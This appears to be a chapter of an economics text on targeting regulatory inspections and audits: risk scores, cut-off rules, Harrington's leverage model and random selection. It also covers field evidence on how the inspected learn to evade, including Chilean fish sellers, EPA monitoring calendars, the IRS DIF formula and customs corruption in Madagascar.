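The Italian study ran computer simulations of past audits. In Senegal, researchers persuaded the tax administration to audit some taxpayers selected using a risk score and others selected by its inspectors, then compared the results.

In *How to Target Enforcement at Scale*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022) built a risk score from firms' tax declarations, merged with records from customs, government contracts and trading partners. They calculated four indicators of discrepancy, such as a firm declaring fewer sales than its customers and customs records imply, and six indicators of anomaly, such as a much lower profit margin than similar firms report. They scored each indicator by how extreme it was and chose the weights by judgement, giving more to discrepancies because a low margin may only mean that a firm is badly run. They then added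 up the scores over four years, with slightly more weight on recent years. They avoided machine learning, partly because inspectors needed to understand the score and partly because there were few digital records of past audits to learn from.

Inspectors selected half of the full audits, which take place at the firm's premises, and the other half were selected by risk score. Desk audits, which an inspector does alone from the office, were selected in the same two ways, except for a small share chosen by lottery. In the first year, 284 firms were selected for desk audits by score and 263 by the tax authority, but only 33 firms were on both lists, according to EDI (2018), the research programme that supported the trial.

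Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) report in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* that, compared with audits chosen by inspectors, those chosen by the score were 17 percentage points less likely to happen, detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. They didn't reduce corruption either, though reducing it is one of the usual reasons for taking the choice away from officials.

Estimates of how much less evasion the score found vary widely between versions of the study. The 2022 version, which had only partial data, found no significant difference in the amount detected, while an earlier summary of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* put the gap at 89%. It therefore seems wise to conclude little more from these estimates than that the score didn't find more evasion.

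One of several possible reasons is that the inspectors may have neglected the score's cases or put less effort into them. They could tell which cases were not their own because the researchers had marked them "New methods" in the spreadsheets. They were supposed to work through all their cases in a random order, but nobody could enforce this. If they did treat the score's cases differently, the trial partly measured how inspectors feel about being told whom to audit, which an agency could do something about.

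The score may also have measured the wrong thing. It treated low declared sales as a sign of risk, and the firms chosen by inspectors declared 53% more turnover on average than those chosen by the score. If two firms hide the same share of their sales, the larger one owes more tax. Changing the score's weights to reflect this would be easy. OSHA's lists had a similar weakness because they ranked by injury rate rather than the number of injuries.

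Another possible explanation is that the inspectors knew more. Bachas and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, pointing to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. They estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. The 2022 results are consistent with this explanation. Third-party records existed for only about 28% of taxpayers. Audits selected by the score were more likely than those selected by inspectors to uncover evasion among firms with such records, but less likely among firms without them.

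That last pattern suggests using a score to choose among firms whose activity shows up in other people's records, and having inspectors choose among the rest. Officials in Dakar don't outperform formulas at every task, however. *Discretion versus algorithms* (2026) describes a randomised trial there in which an algorithm valued property for tax better than officials did. Valuing a house may be an easier job for a formula, since an owner can't hide the building.

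Even an accurate score may achieve little if the agency can't act on it. The International Growth Centre reports that a model in one Indian state was good at identifying ghost firms, which exist only to sell fake invoices, but using it to choose inspections didn't necessarily lead to more enforcement. The model had learned from signs that only loosely matched what officials could prove in law, and the audit teams lacked the time and staff to follow up.

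## Turning scores into inspections

A risk score ranks firms, but the agency still has to decide which ones to inspect, how often, and how much to leave to chance. It can inspect every firm whose score exceeds a fixed cut-off, visit firms more often after they fail an inspection and less often after they pass, or select firms at random. The same number of visits can produce very different behaviour under these three rules, because they give firms different reasons to comply.

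### Auditing everyone below a line

The case for a cut-off comes from tax theory. In *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework*, Reinganum and Wilde (1985) modelled a tax agency that announces its audit rule before anyone files a return. The agency audits everyone who reports an income below the cut-off and nobody else. They showed that this rule never does worse than random audits, and that it is the cheapest way to get honest reports if taxes and fines are lump sums, which don't rise with income.

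Suppose everyone who earns at least 20,000 owes a tax of 3,000, and everyone else owes nothing. The agency audits every report below 20,000. Someone who earns 50,000 but claims to earn 15,000 would certainly be audited. Claiming 25,000 would avoid an audit, but the tax would still be 3,000. So nobody gains by lying, and the agency never has to audit people who admit to owing the tax, whereas a lottery would waste some audits on them.

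If the tax is a share of income, people who earn more than the cut-off can still underpay safely. At a rate of 20%, the person who earns 50,000 can report exactly 20,000 and pay 4,000 instead of 10,000, with no chance of an audit. Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 account of this research, says that a cut-off still raises more revenue at less cost than a lottery. But Kim Border and Joel Sobel, two other economists who worked on the problem there, found that it is better to lower the chance of an audit gradually as reported income rises. Their ideal scheme also pays a rebate to people whom an audit proves honest, though Border didn't expect any legislature to adopt that part.

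The most important assumption is that the agency can commit to its audit rule before it reads the returns. When a cut-off works, everyone the agency audits has told the truth, so the audits bring in no extra tax. An agency that chose its audits after reading the returns would skip them, and taxpayers who expected this would all claim low incomes. Reinganum and Wilde later built a model with Michael Graetz in which the agency cannot commit and audits only when it expects to gain. In that model, some high earners lie and the agency audits some of the low reports. If more people become willing to cheat, low reports look more suspicious, the agency audits more of them, and each would-be cheat lies less often. In the simplest version, these effects cancel out and the amount of cheating stays the same.

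Real agencies fall between the two models. As Caltech points out, the IRS comes closest to commitment when its computers compare the wages on a return with the employer's report, because everyone knows a mismatch will show up. Its secret DIF formula involves no commitment. Italy has gone further than wage matching by disclosing a cut-off to small businesses.

Dilmé and Garrett (2017), in *Residual Deterrence*, explain why commitment is hard to sustain. The people who carry out inspections often gain from convictions rather than from deterrence, and firms may not believe announcements about future enforcement. Inspections under a perfectly successful cut-off would find no violations, so an agency that judges its staff by hit rate pushes them to abandon it. Convictions can partly make up for the missing commitment. Starting to police an industry takes money and time, because the agency has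 to hire specialists and learn how the industry works. Once it has caught somebody, it will probably keep looking for a while, and other firms know this. That would explain why offending often drops after a well-publicised case and then gradually rises again.

### Harrington's two groups

The cut-off does not depend on how a taxpayer behaved last year. In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988), the economist Winston Harrington showed how much an agency can gain by using past behaviour. *Regulatory dealing* summarises the puzzle he wanted to explain. The US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violators it found, and the penalties it could expect to impose were small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms complied much of the time.

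In Harrington's model, the agency sorts firms into group 1, which inspectors rarely visit, and group 2, which they visit often. A firm caught violating the rules in group 1 moves to group 2, and a firm that passes an inspection in group 2 has a chance of moving back.

Suppose complying costs a firm 10,000 a period and the fine for a violation is 15,000. Inspectors visit firms in group 1 with a probability of 10% and firms in group 2 with a probability of 50%, and one clean inspection is enough to leave group 2. The firm values a cost next period at 95% of the same cost today. Consider a firm that violates in group 1 and complies in group 2. Let V₁ and V₂ be the present value of everything it will pay, starting from each group:

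V₁ = −0.1 × 15,000 + 0.95 × (0.9 V₁ + 0.1 V₂)

V₂ = −10,000 + 0.95 × (0.5 V₁ + 0.5 V₂)

The solution is V₁ ≈ −56,000 and V₂ ≈ −69,800, so being in group 1 rather than group 2 is worth about 13,700 to the firm. If it violated for one period in group 2 and then went back to its plan, it would get

−0.5 × 15,000 + 0.95 × V₂ ≈ −73,800.

In group 2, complying leaves the firm about 4,000 better off than violating, even though complying costs 10,000 and the expected fine for a violation is only 7,500. The firm complies because a clean inspection gets it out of group 2. Economists call this extra pressure "leverage." In group 1 there is no such reward, and the firm does better by violating.

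The firm spends an average of ten periods in group 1 before inspectors catch it, then two periods in group 2. It therefore complies one sixth of the time, and inspectors visit it in 16.7% of periods. If inspectors visited every firm at that rate regardless of its record, the expected fine would be 2,500 and no firm with these costs would comply.

Uniform inspection is a weak benchmark, though. The agency could permanently pick one sixth of the firms and visit each of them slightly more than two thirds of the time, which would raise the expected fine above 10,000. That would secure the same compliance with an average inspection rate of about 11%. Harrington's scheme needs fewer inspections than this only if the agency adjusts its inspection rates. Halving both rates, to 5% and 25%, lowers the average to 8.3%, and the firm still complies in group 2. But complying then saves the firm only about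 300 on total costs of nearly 69,000, so a small mistake about the odds would lead it to violate instead.

Oddly, the firms in good standing under the scheme are also the ones breaking the law. With the original rates, this is true of every firm whose compliance cost is between 1,500 and about 27,000. Firms with lower costs always comply, and firms with higher costs never do.

Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found that the agency can save inspections by moving firms into the target group at random instead of waiting to catch them in violation. Firms still need a clean inspection to leave the group. The agency then has no reason to inspect firms outside it. The economist Joseph Greenberg had proposed a third group for habitual offenders, with no way out, which cuts violations dramatically in theory. But if inspectors sometimes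 accuse an innocent firm, every firm eventually ends up in that third group.

### Students in the two groups

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested Harrington's model on 114 students at Purdue University, who played for money. The computer inspected 20% of the time in group 1, with a fine of 50, and 50% of the time in group 2, with a fine of 300. They varied the cost of complying and the chance that a clean inspection would let a student out of group 2.

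| Cost of complying | Chance of leaving after a clean inspection | Predicted violation rate | Observed violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 18% |
| 200 | 10% | 100% | 49% |
| 200 | 90% | 0% | 37% |
| 375 | 10% | 100% | 81% |
| 375 | 90% | 100% | 64% |

The test of leverage is the case where complying costs 200, more than the expected fine of 150. The model predicted that raising the chance of leaving from 10% to 90% would cut violations by 100 percentage points. They fell by 12 points, a much smaller but statistically significant drop. A better chance of leaving also reduced violations when complying cost 375, even though violating was always cheaper at that cost. In group 1 the students mostly cheated, as the model predicted.

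Cason and Gangadharan explain the gap by supposing that people make mistakes, but fewer when mistakes cost more. Risk aversion didn't help explain the data. Cason and Gangadharan had avoided the best-tuned version of the scheme because people rarely learn to make the right choice when it is only slightly better. So the 8.3% in the example above probably can't be achieved, and an agency that wants leverage should offer firms a clear gain from getting out.

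The limited evidence from real inspectorates points the same way. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American pulp and paper mills by the economist Eric Helland, which found that mills caught violating were inspected more often for three to six months. A study of Canadian petroleum storage sites found that inspections deter later violations, but only slightly. Harrington's puzzle may also have an answer other than leverage. *Regulatory dealing* proposes that the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

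### One owner, several plants

An agency can also use a firm's record at one site to decide how often to inspect its other sites. The Texas environmental regulator does this for hazardous waste and water pollution. It scores each plant on its violations over the past five years and each firm on a weighted average of its plants' scores. Leisten and Vreugdenhil (2026), in *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages*, studied 7,379 plants there between 2012 and 2020. Inspectors visited an average plant with a clean record in 28% of years, compared with 44% for one whose plant and firm scores were both at the worst percentile. Plants with the same owner tended to have similar numbers of violations per inspection, with a correlation of about 0.5.

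The researchers fitted a model of how owners respond, then simulated a budget increase large enough to raise the chance of a visit by an average of ten percentage points. They compared several ways of allocating the extra visits with spreading them regardless of scores. At multi-plant firms, the social cost of violations was 55% lower when the visits targeted plants with bad scores of their own and 76% lower when they targeted plants whose owners had bad scores. The gap is much smaller across all firms (42% versus 48%) because most plants in Texas are their owner's only one.

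Better targeting accounts for only 8.7 of the 76 points. The other 67.5 come from owners taking more care because a violation at one of their plants would bring inspectors to all of them. This deterrent effect requires owners to believe that the agency will carry out its threat. The gain from targeting doesn't, since an agency that wants to reduce pollution would send inspectors to responsive plants anyway. These figures come from a simulation in which owners know the scores and the rule, and the agency keeps to it. In the actual data, violations at a plant fell when its chance of inspection rose, which supports the deterrent effect but doesn't establish its size.

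Sharing records between plants could also help a dishonest owner learn what to hide. Leisten and Vreugdenhil looked for this among firms with plants in different regions, which have different inspectors, and found no sign of it. They also found that counting a slightly longer history in the score would help, but counting a very long one would do harm, because a score that hardly changes gives an owner little reason to behave well this year. Similarly, the students complied less because they had little hope of leaving group 2.

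### Fewer checks for clean imports

Importers of some plant products can earn fewer inspections at the Australian border. The scheme covered 21 categories of goods in late 2016, including dried apricots, almonds and green coffee beans. In the simplest version, officers inspect every consignment until a set number in a row pass. They then inspect a random fraction, and go back to inspecting everything as soon as one fails. Hester, Rossiter and colleagues (2017), in *What about the incentive properties of biosecurity inspection rules?*, also describe a more forgiving version. After a failure, officers check the next four consignments. If all four pass, the importer keeps its reduced rate, unless another failure follows too soon.

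The simple rule sorts importers without a statistical model. Suppose an importer qualifies for reduced inspection after ten clean consignments, and officers then inspect a quarter of its consignments. In the long run, they would inspect about 27% of an importer's consignments if 1% were contaminated, and about 76% if 20% were.

It is less clear that such a rule makes importers more careful. Rossiter and Hester (2017), in *Designing Biosecurity Inspection Regimes to Account for Stakeholder Incentives*, modelled an importer that chooses how much to spend on keeping pests out. They concluded that the rules suit goods for which a one-off investment reduces contamination cheaply, and for which inspections or failures are expensive. Harrington's group 1 helps explain the preference for one-off investments. An importer that relies on extra care can relax once officers come less often, but one that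 has bought a seed-cleaning machine will probably keep using it.

In laboratory experiments, students played importers choosing between suppliers. According to Hester and colleagues, those who received more information about the rule seemed to choose suppliers with a lower biosecurity risk. The simple version worked about as well as the forgiving one, and importers may understand it better. Explaining a rule like this is less risky than explaining most, because it depends on what officers find in the consignment rather than on what the importer writes down.

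The government tried the simple rule on peat and some vegetable seeds between August 2016 and December 2017, with less encouraging results. *Testing incentive-based drivers for importer compliance* (Rossiter, Mody and colleagues, 2019) found little evidence that importers changed their behaviour. Their savings were fairly small, which may partly explain this. Problems in carrying out the trial also affected the results, so it is weak evidence against the incentive. For now, there is better evidence that the Australian rules save inspections than that they improve imports.

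### Clients that nobody expects to be inspected

All of these rules leave some group with few visits, and its members usually know who they are. The danger shows up in financial auditing, where the inspected are themselves inspectors of a kind. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks the work of firms that audit American listed companies, and mostly picks audits where it thinks the accounts are likeliest to be wrong. A majority of US audit partners try to predict which of their audits it will choose, according to a survey cited by Bhaskar, in *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?*

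Bhaskar had participants play auditors for 20 rounds, each with two clients, one riskier than the other. They could divide up to six units of effort between the clients. For about half the participants, inspectors had a 47.5% chance each round of reviewing their work for the riskier client and a 2.5% chance of reviewing their work for the safer one.

The prospect of inspection raised effort on the riskier client from 2.5 units to 3.4. Effort on the safer client fell from 2.4 to 2.3, a statistically insignificant change. But participants made worse decisions about the safer client. They approved its accounts 15% of the time despite a strong warning that the accounts were wrong, compared with 7% when there were no inspections. That difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.064), though a smaller preliminary study found a larger increase, from 2% to 19%.

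This differs somewhat from the reaction of the 900 firms in the first section's example, which worked out that they were safe and stopped complying. Bhaskar set the payoffs so that inspections didn't change which choices earned the most money, and attributes the bad decisions to anxiety about the riskier client. In another small study, the problem disappeared when participants had seven units of effort instead of six. So the harm to the low-risk group may depend on how stretched people are. That harm seems likely at a firm with one safety manager and two sites, only one of which expects an inspector.

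The PCAOB has started to choose some audits to inspect at random. This makes it harder for auditors to guess which work will go unchecked, but Bhaskar warns that it could make them more anxious if they feel that inspections are likely and that they can do nothing to manage the risk.

### How large a random share should be

Besides supplying training data, random inspections can measure what the score misses and deter violations at firms it ranks as low-risk. Measurement and deterrence need very different numbers of visits.

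The agency should draw its lottery from the firms that the score would not have selected, so that it can estimate how many violations it is missing. Suppose it inspects 300 of these firms and finds no violations. The previous section's shortcut for rare events, used in reverse, gives 3 / 300, so the agency can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1%. If it finds six violations, its best estimate is 2%, with a range from roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. These figures assume that inspectors notice every violation. If they notice only half, 300 inspections without a finding would show only that the rate is below about 2%.

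The number of visits needed to estimate the violation rate hardly depends on how many firms there are. Three hundred visits give about as precise an estimate for 100,000 firms as for 10,000, although a 1% violation rate among 100,000 firms still means 1,000 violators.

Deterring firms through random inspections takes more visits as the number of firms grows. At the 10% break-even probability from the first section, an agency relying only on a lottery would need 10,000 visits a year to deter 100,000 firms. Three hundred visits would give each firm a 0.3% chance of inspection, which shouldn't deter any firm that does the calculation. The students' behaviour suggests that there would still be a slight effect, since people respond gradually to changes in the odds instead of all switching at the break-even point. Still, randomly inspecting a small share of a large population mainly provides information.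 A minimum chance like the 28% that clean plants face in Texas could deter violations.

Concentrating extra visits on a few randomly chosen firms doesn't generally help either. Leisten and Vreugdenhil simulated such crackdowns in Texas and found that violations caused 19% more harm than when the same visits were spread across all plants. Concentration makes more sense where an even spread would leave every firm far below break-even, as in the earlier example of 60 visits among 1,000 firms.

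An agency that regulates only 40 firms can give each one a 10% chance of a visit by inspecting four at random, but it learns little from so few inspections. If exactly one of the 40 is breaking the law, the agency has to inspect 38 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

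## How the inspected learn who will be inspected

The firms and students in the previous section's examples had been told their chance of an inspection. Outside models and laboratories, people usually have to find it out themselves. They can watch when inspectors come, read a published timetable, compare those who were inspected with those who weren't, or pay an insider.

### Selling banned fish in Chile

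Pacific hake is the fish that low- and middle-income Chileans eat most, and overfishing has badly depleted it. Chile bans catching and selling it every September, when it reproduces. The fishing boats are small, scattered along the coast and out at night, so the national fisheries agency, Sernapesca, decided to inspect stalls in outdoor markets instead. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) turned the inspections of September 2015 into an experiment, which they describe in *Slippery Fish*.

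Chilean fish sellers travel in groups that set up in different neighbourhoods on different days of the week. The researchers randomly chose 83 of 106 groups for inspection. Inspectors visited 39 of the 83 on a fixed weekly schedule and the other 44 on days that changed from week to week. The researchers also assigned some groups one visit a week and others two. A seller caught with fresh hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

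To find out what inspectors were missing, the researchers sent people posing as ordinary customers on about 900 visits during the month to try to buy hake. Unpredictable inspections cut the share of stalls willing to sell them hake by 19 percentage points, compared with groups that had no inspections. Predictable inspections cut it by 6 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

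The 19-point estimate has a wide margin of error, from about 1 to 38 points, partly because only nine groups received neither inspections nor a publicity campaign that the researchers tested at the same time. The comparison between the two kinds of schedule is more reliable because it involves many more groups, and the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.036). Keeping inspectors on call for unpredictable visits cost Sernapesca 10% more overall, but only about a third as much per fish saved.

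A fixed schedule let sellers find out where the inspectors wouldn't be. Suppose a group alternates between two markets and inspectors visit it once a week. If they chose the market by tossing a coin, the first four visits would all fall on the same market only one time in eight. A seller who sees this happen can be fairly confident that the other market is safe. In the second half of the month, sellers who had met inspectors in several markets cut their hake sales by 9 points more than those who had always met them in the same market on the same weekday. Some of the latter sold hake in the other market and didn't open their stall at all on inspection day. (Sernapesca chose which of a group's markets to visit, partly for its own convenience, so this part of the evidence isn't experimental.)

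Sellers also learned how to get through an inspection. Some kept the hake in a cooler behind the price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and said it was frozen fish caught in August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was also illegal, but inspectors seldom fined anyone for it. Many of these sellers told shoppers the fish was actually fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to offer "frozen" hake.

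Both tricks, hiding hake and freezing it, were rare at the start of the month. By the end, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in the inspected groups were using one or the other, and after four visits virtually all of them were. Nobody did either in markets far from any inspection, but about 4% of sellers did in uninspected markets within ten kilometres of inspected ones, probably because they had heard about the inspectors.

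Because of these tricks, an agency that relied on what its inspectors could see would have overestimated the effect of inspections. Inspections reduced sales of fresh hake on open display by 18 points, but when hidden and frozen hake are included, the reduction is 13 points and no longer statistically significant.

### When more visits teach more

One inspection visit a week cut hake sales by 16 points, while two visits a week cut them by only 7. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.28), but Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak have a model that explains how it could be real. In the model, sellers learn from each visit how often inspectors come and how they search.

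A seller starts with a vague belief about the daily chance of a visit, as if from having already seen a visits in m days. After another n days with Y visits, the seller's estimate is

(a + Y) / (m + n).

Let g(Y) be the chance that hiding the fish works, which rises with the number of visits the seller has been through. The chance of a fine for someone who hides the fish is then

(a + Y) / (m + n) × (1 − g(Y)).

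In this example with invented numbers, two hake sellers, Ana and Luis, both begin as if they had seen one inspection in 20 days. Over the next ten days, Ana gets five visits and Luis gets two. Ana now puts the daily chance of a visit at 6/30, or 20%, and Luis puts it at 3/30, or 10%. But Ana has found a hiding place that works 70% of the time and Luis hasn't, so her daily chance of a fine is 6% and his is 10%. If selling hake earns $15 a day and the fine is $200, the break-even chance is 7.5%. Luis therefore stops selling, while Ana, who has been inspected more than twice as often, continues as long as hiding the fish costs almost nothing.

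In the researchers' simulations, frequent visits deter sellers more than infrequent ones at first, less for a while, and more again once sellers have learned everything they can. In the real markets, the two frequencies had similar effects early in September, but by the end of the month the sellers who got more visits were selling more hake. A study that stopped after a week would have missed this difference, and even a month is too short to show the long-run effect.

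The Chilean government chose to expand the publicity campaign, which used letters, leaflets and posters to ask shoppers not to buy hake in September. The campaign had cut sales by about as much as inspections had. Sellers who faced only the campaign never hid or froze their fish, because they had no inspectors to deceive. The government also reasonably suspected that sellers would think of more tricks if the inspections went on for years.

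### An air monitor with a calendar

Some agencies publish the rule they use to choose whom to inspect, as Italy's tax agency does for small businesses. At the end of each year, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) posts on its website a calendar of the days it will measure air pollution in the next year. Many of its monitors catch airborne particles on a filter, which someone has to collect and take to a laboratory. Running such a site costs about $41,000 a year if it operates every day and about $21,000 if it operates every sixth day.

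*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used a satellite that passes over every morning and measures how much particles in the air dim sunlight to compare monitored and unmonitored days. The air surrounding 1,193 sites that monitored pollution every sixth day between 2001 and 2013 was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was flat over the five unmonitored days and dropped on the sixth.

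It is hard to think of an innocent cause that would follow a six-day cycle. Zou also found no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around about 800 sites that mostly follow the six-day schedule but measure pollutants with no legal limit. When a six-day monitor closed for good, the gap around it disappeared.

The size of the gap varied with a county's particle level in the previous month. It was more than 7% if that level had been above the annual legal limit, and there was no gap if the level had been far below it. Counties that break the limit can lose federal money for roads, and their factories face stricter permits and more inspections. People had the calendar all along, but it seems that they used it only when a bad reading could have led to these penalties.

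It is less clear who was lowering pollution on monitored days. Factories don't usually see last month's readings, but local governments do, and they can lower pollution for a day. Many issue "Action Day" warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou found that a new warning was about 10% more likely on a monitored day. That amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so warnings probably account for a small part of the gap between monitored and unmonitored days.

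Industry may account for more of the gap. Counties with a lot of wood-product manufacturing were especially likely to have large gaps. Wood plants run at about 60% of capacity on average and can choose which days to run, whereas a coal power station that runs around the clock can't easily shut down for a day. However, this is a correlation across counties, and nobody observed an official asking a plant to pause.

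After a monitor closed, the air got dirtier on what would have been monitoring days and hardly changed on the others. This also suggests that polluters had cut some pollution on monitored days rather than just moving it to other days, so the monitoring schedule slightly improved the air. Most of the recorded improvement was still gaming, because a monitor that runs only one day in six records the full 1.6% drop on that day, while the true average falls by less than 0.3%.

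An obvious remedy would be to choose the days at random, but staff would then have to collect filters at short notice. The days could instead be set in advance and kept secret, but local governments might find them out. Measuring more often looks more promising, because the gap was under 0.3% and statistically insignificant at sites that measured every third day. Zou did find some response at the every-third-day sites that were far from a daily monitor.

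This is compatible with the Chilean result, where extra visits gave sellers more chances to study the inspectors and may have backfired. Polluters had already learned everything they needed from the calendar, so extra monitoring days only made it more expensive to look clean.

### Working back from audits to the IRS formula

Outsiders who wanted to know the secret items and weights in DIF, the IRS formula for scoring tax returns, could try to get the data used to build it, or they could study who got audited.

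Susan and Philip Long, a married couple who spent years suing the IRS for its records, tried the first approach. They requested the data from its research audits under the Freedom of Information Act, and in 1979 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act covered such data once the IRS had removed the taxpayers' identities. The IRS worried that a competent statistician could use the data to repeat its calculation of the DIF weights. DIF uses a textbook method, so the same data would probably have given roughly the same weights.

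In 1981 Congress changed the tax code so that the IRS can withhold its standards for selecting returns, and the data behind them, if releasing them would seriously impair enforcement. In 1989 an appeals court held that the change protected the computer tapes the Longs wanted.

Amir Aczel, a statistician, took the second approach in *How to Beat the I.R.S. at Its Own Game* (1994). Aczel collected tax returns, some of which the IRS had audited, and looked for how the audited ones differed. The main difference was that their deductions were large compared with income, and the book gave readers ratios to stay under. This finding is plausible, since the textbook version of the formula can use such ratios. But only the IRS could have checked Aczel's limits against the real ones, and returns that people are willing to share aren't a random sample.

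Even a perfect sample would contain little information about how returns are scored. In fiscal year 2013, managers selected only about 5% of the returns that scored above the DIF cut-off, and an outsider can't distinguish the other 95% from returns with low scores. At that rate, someone whose return was above the cut-off every year would wait 20 years for an audit on average. Even then, the audit might be unrelated to the score, because the IRS chooses most returns for field audits in other ways.

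At the overall audit rate of 0.3%, an accountant with 1,000 clients would see about three audits a year, far too few to estimate a formula with many items. A tax-preparation company with ten million clients would see about 30,000, enough to find real patterns, although it would still have to separate the DIF audits from the rest and work out a different formula for each class of return.

No outsider is known to have recovered the scoring weights. Outsiders have only a list of plausible warning signs, such as deductions that are large relative to income. But a cheat only needs to know which changes lower the score, and can then hide income in a way that leaves the return looking ordinary.

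### Choosing the inspector in Madagascar

Insiders can tell people how an agency selects cases, or change the selection for a fee. The best evidence comes from Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, where an average of 16 inspectors each oversaw the collection of $17 million a year, or 1.3% of the country's taxes. Importers there hire brokers to file their customs declarations. The customs software is supposed to give each new declaration to the inspector with the fewest waiting, so that a broker can't know who will get it.

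In *Corruption in Customs*, Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) tested whether declarations were assigned to inspectors at random. If they were, an inspector who handled 6% of all declarations should also have handled about 6% of each broker's. A typical broker filed 173 declarations in half a year, so this inspector should have received about ten of them. The chance of receiving more than 18 would be below 1%, and receiving 40 would be practically impossible.

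The researchers ran this test on every pair of inspector and broker, using simulations to allow for uncertainty about how fast each inspector worked. Between January 2015 and November 2017, about 10% of declarations went to an inspector who was seeing that broker's declarations suspiciously often. The figure was 9.7% in an earlier draft, *Technology (Ab)use and Corruption in Customs* (2020). It includes some declarations that would have reached the same inspector anyway and misses any bribe that a broker paid after an honest draw, so it isn't a count of rigged declarations.

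A second check makes chance an unlikely explanation. The researchers ran the test on tax-exempt goods and on goods from trusted importers, which nobody inspects. Brokers have little reason to care who handles either kind, and the suspicious share was 0% for tax-exempt goods and 1% for trusted importers' goods.

The declarations in suspicious pairings were riskier than the rest. When an inspector's share of a broker's declarations was ten percentage points higher than it should have been, those declarations had risk scores that were on average half a point higher on a nine-point scale, and their declared prices were about 6% lower relative to the usual price for such goods. Yet inspectors cleared them about 20%, or roughly four hours, faster than similar declarations. Inspectors were also 2.8 percentage points less likely to record fraud, a big difference given an average of 8%.

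Brokers paying to get a lenient inspector would explain these facts. A bribe is worth most when the tax is high and the declared price is false, so brokers would divert those declarations and leave the honest ones to the software. An inspector who has already agreed to let the goods through has no reason to spend time on them, and quick clearance gives other people less time to notice.

Chalendard and colleagues did not observe any bribes, but they ruled out several other explanations, such as inspectors specialising in certain goods or getting to know certain brokers. There was also plenty of circumstantial evidence. One inspector had worked at the port for seven months without ever handling a declaration from some of the brokers. An outside auditor noticed that someone was using the software's administrator account several times a day, when a few times a year is normal, and noticed long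 queues outside the office of the head of IT. The port manager, who could reassign declarations by hand, did so in ways that made the imbalance worse. After seeing the researchers' first results, the manager acknowledged that manipulation was common.

Without the scheme, the suspicious declarations would have brought in an estimated 26% more tax, or about $3,000 each, and the port's total tax revenue would have been 3% higher. (The 2020 draft put the loss at 4%.) These figures are rough because they depend on guessing the true value of the goods. In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55% of the loss.

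A manager who judged inspectors by the tax they collected might well have given bonuses to the most corrupt ones. Suspicious declarations brought in an average of $11,423, compared with $10,446 for all declarations, because the goods were taxed so heavily that even a fraction of the tax due exceeded the overall average.

### A lottery with missing tickets

After seeing an early version of these results, the customs service suspended the head of IT and punished several inspectors. In November 2017 it also handed the assignment of declarations to GasyNet, a public-private partnership that already supplied its risk scores. GasyNet used its own software to choose inspectors at random. The suspicious pairings almost disappeared, and the tax collected per declaration rose.

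The pairings came back about four months later. GasyNet relied on an automatic message from the customs system to learn that a broker had filed a declaration. Customs IT staff had learned to switch this message off temporarily. GasyNet never heard about declarations filed during those periods, so it couldn't assign them at random, and brokers in the scheme could get their preferred inspectors again.

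In about a year, GasyNet missed 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or roughly 7%. Many belonged to brokers who happened to file at the wrong moment, and only 36% of the missed declarations went to an inspector who was seeing that broker suspiciously often. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that honest treatment would have more than doubled the tax on that 36%, and that the port was again losing about 2.6% of its revenue. The scheme covered fewer declarations than before but cost more tax on each, and the reform's tax gains didn't last.

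GasyNet's lottery worked throughout for the declarations that reached it. There were hardly any suspicious pairings among them, and the few that occurred had no connection with risk or lenient treatment. But some declarations bypassed the lottery. GasyNet eventually found them simply by comparing the declarations it had assigned each day with those that had cleared customs. Better IT systems later ended the practice.

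Reforms like this one also need someone willing to carry them out. The researchers thank the former head of customs for making the reforms "at high personal cost". In a later World Bank article, Fernandes, Raballand and Chalendard argue that governments should protect the technical staff who do this work from retaliation and back them politically.

### Better information for the same inspectors

Better risk information should have helped inspectors if they were missing fraud because they didn't know where to look. Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) tested this in Madagascar between October 2018 and February 2019, in *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* Working with the customs service, they randomly chose some high-risk declarations to come with detailed comments, such as typical prices or details of the importer's earlier shipments. They marked others to tell inspectors that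 someone would check their work afterwards.

The comments made inspectors 3.1 percentage points more likely to report fraud, but raised the tax collected by only about one percentage point. The effect on tax was even smaller where the potential tax was large. An honest inspector would presumably make the biggest corrections in such cases, but importers can also afford the biggest bribes in them.

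The warnings about later checks did even less. Inspectors put more containers through the scanner, but they didn't find more fraud or collect more tax. Perhaps they didn't expect to be punished. In an earlier survey, only 6% of inspectors said that customs punishes unethical behaviour. The trial also followed a series of strikes and overlapped with a presidential election, so inspectors may have expected their bosses to be gone soon.

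More detailed advice had larger effects. For a small number of suspicious declarations, GasyNet wrote a full report on what the goods were probably worth. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that these reports raised the chance of a fraud finding by 21.7 percentage points and the tax collected by 5.2 points. However, importers had declared values 37% below GasyNet's on average, so inspectors who had GasyNet's estimate still left most of the difference uncorrected. A better risk score can't do much for an agency if some of its inspectors have already taken bribes to decide the result.

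### What makes learning fast or slow

The most obvious reason some people learn faster than others is that they deal with inspectors more often. The fish sellers met inspectors once or twice a week and had adapted within a month. A typical broker in Toamasina filed about seven declarations a week and could quickly tell which inspectors were easy to deal with. A taxpayer, by contrast, may never be audited.

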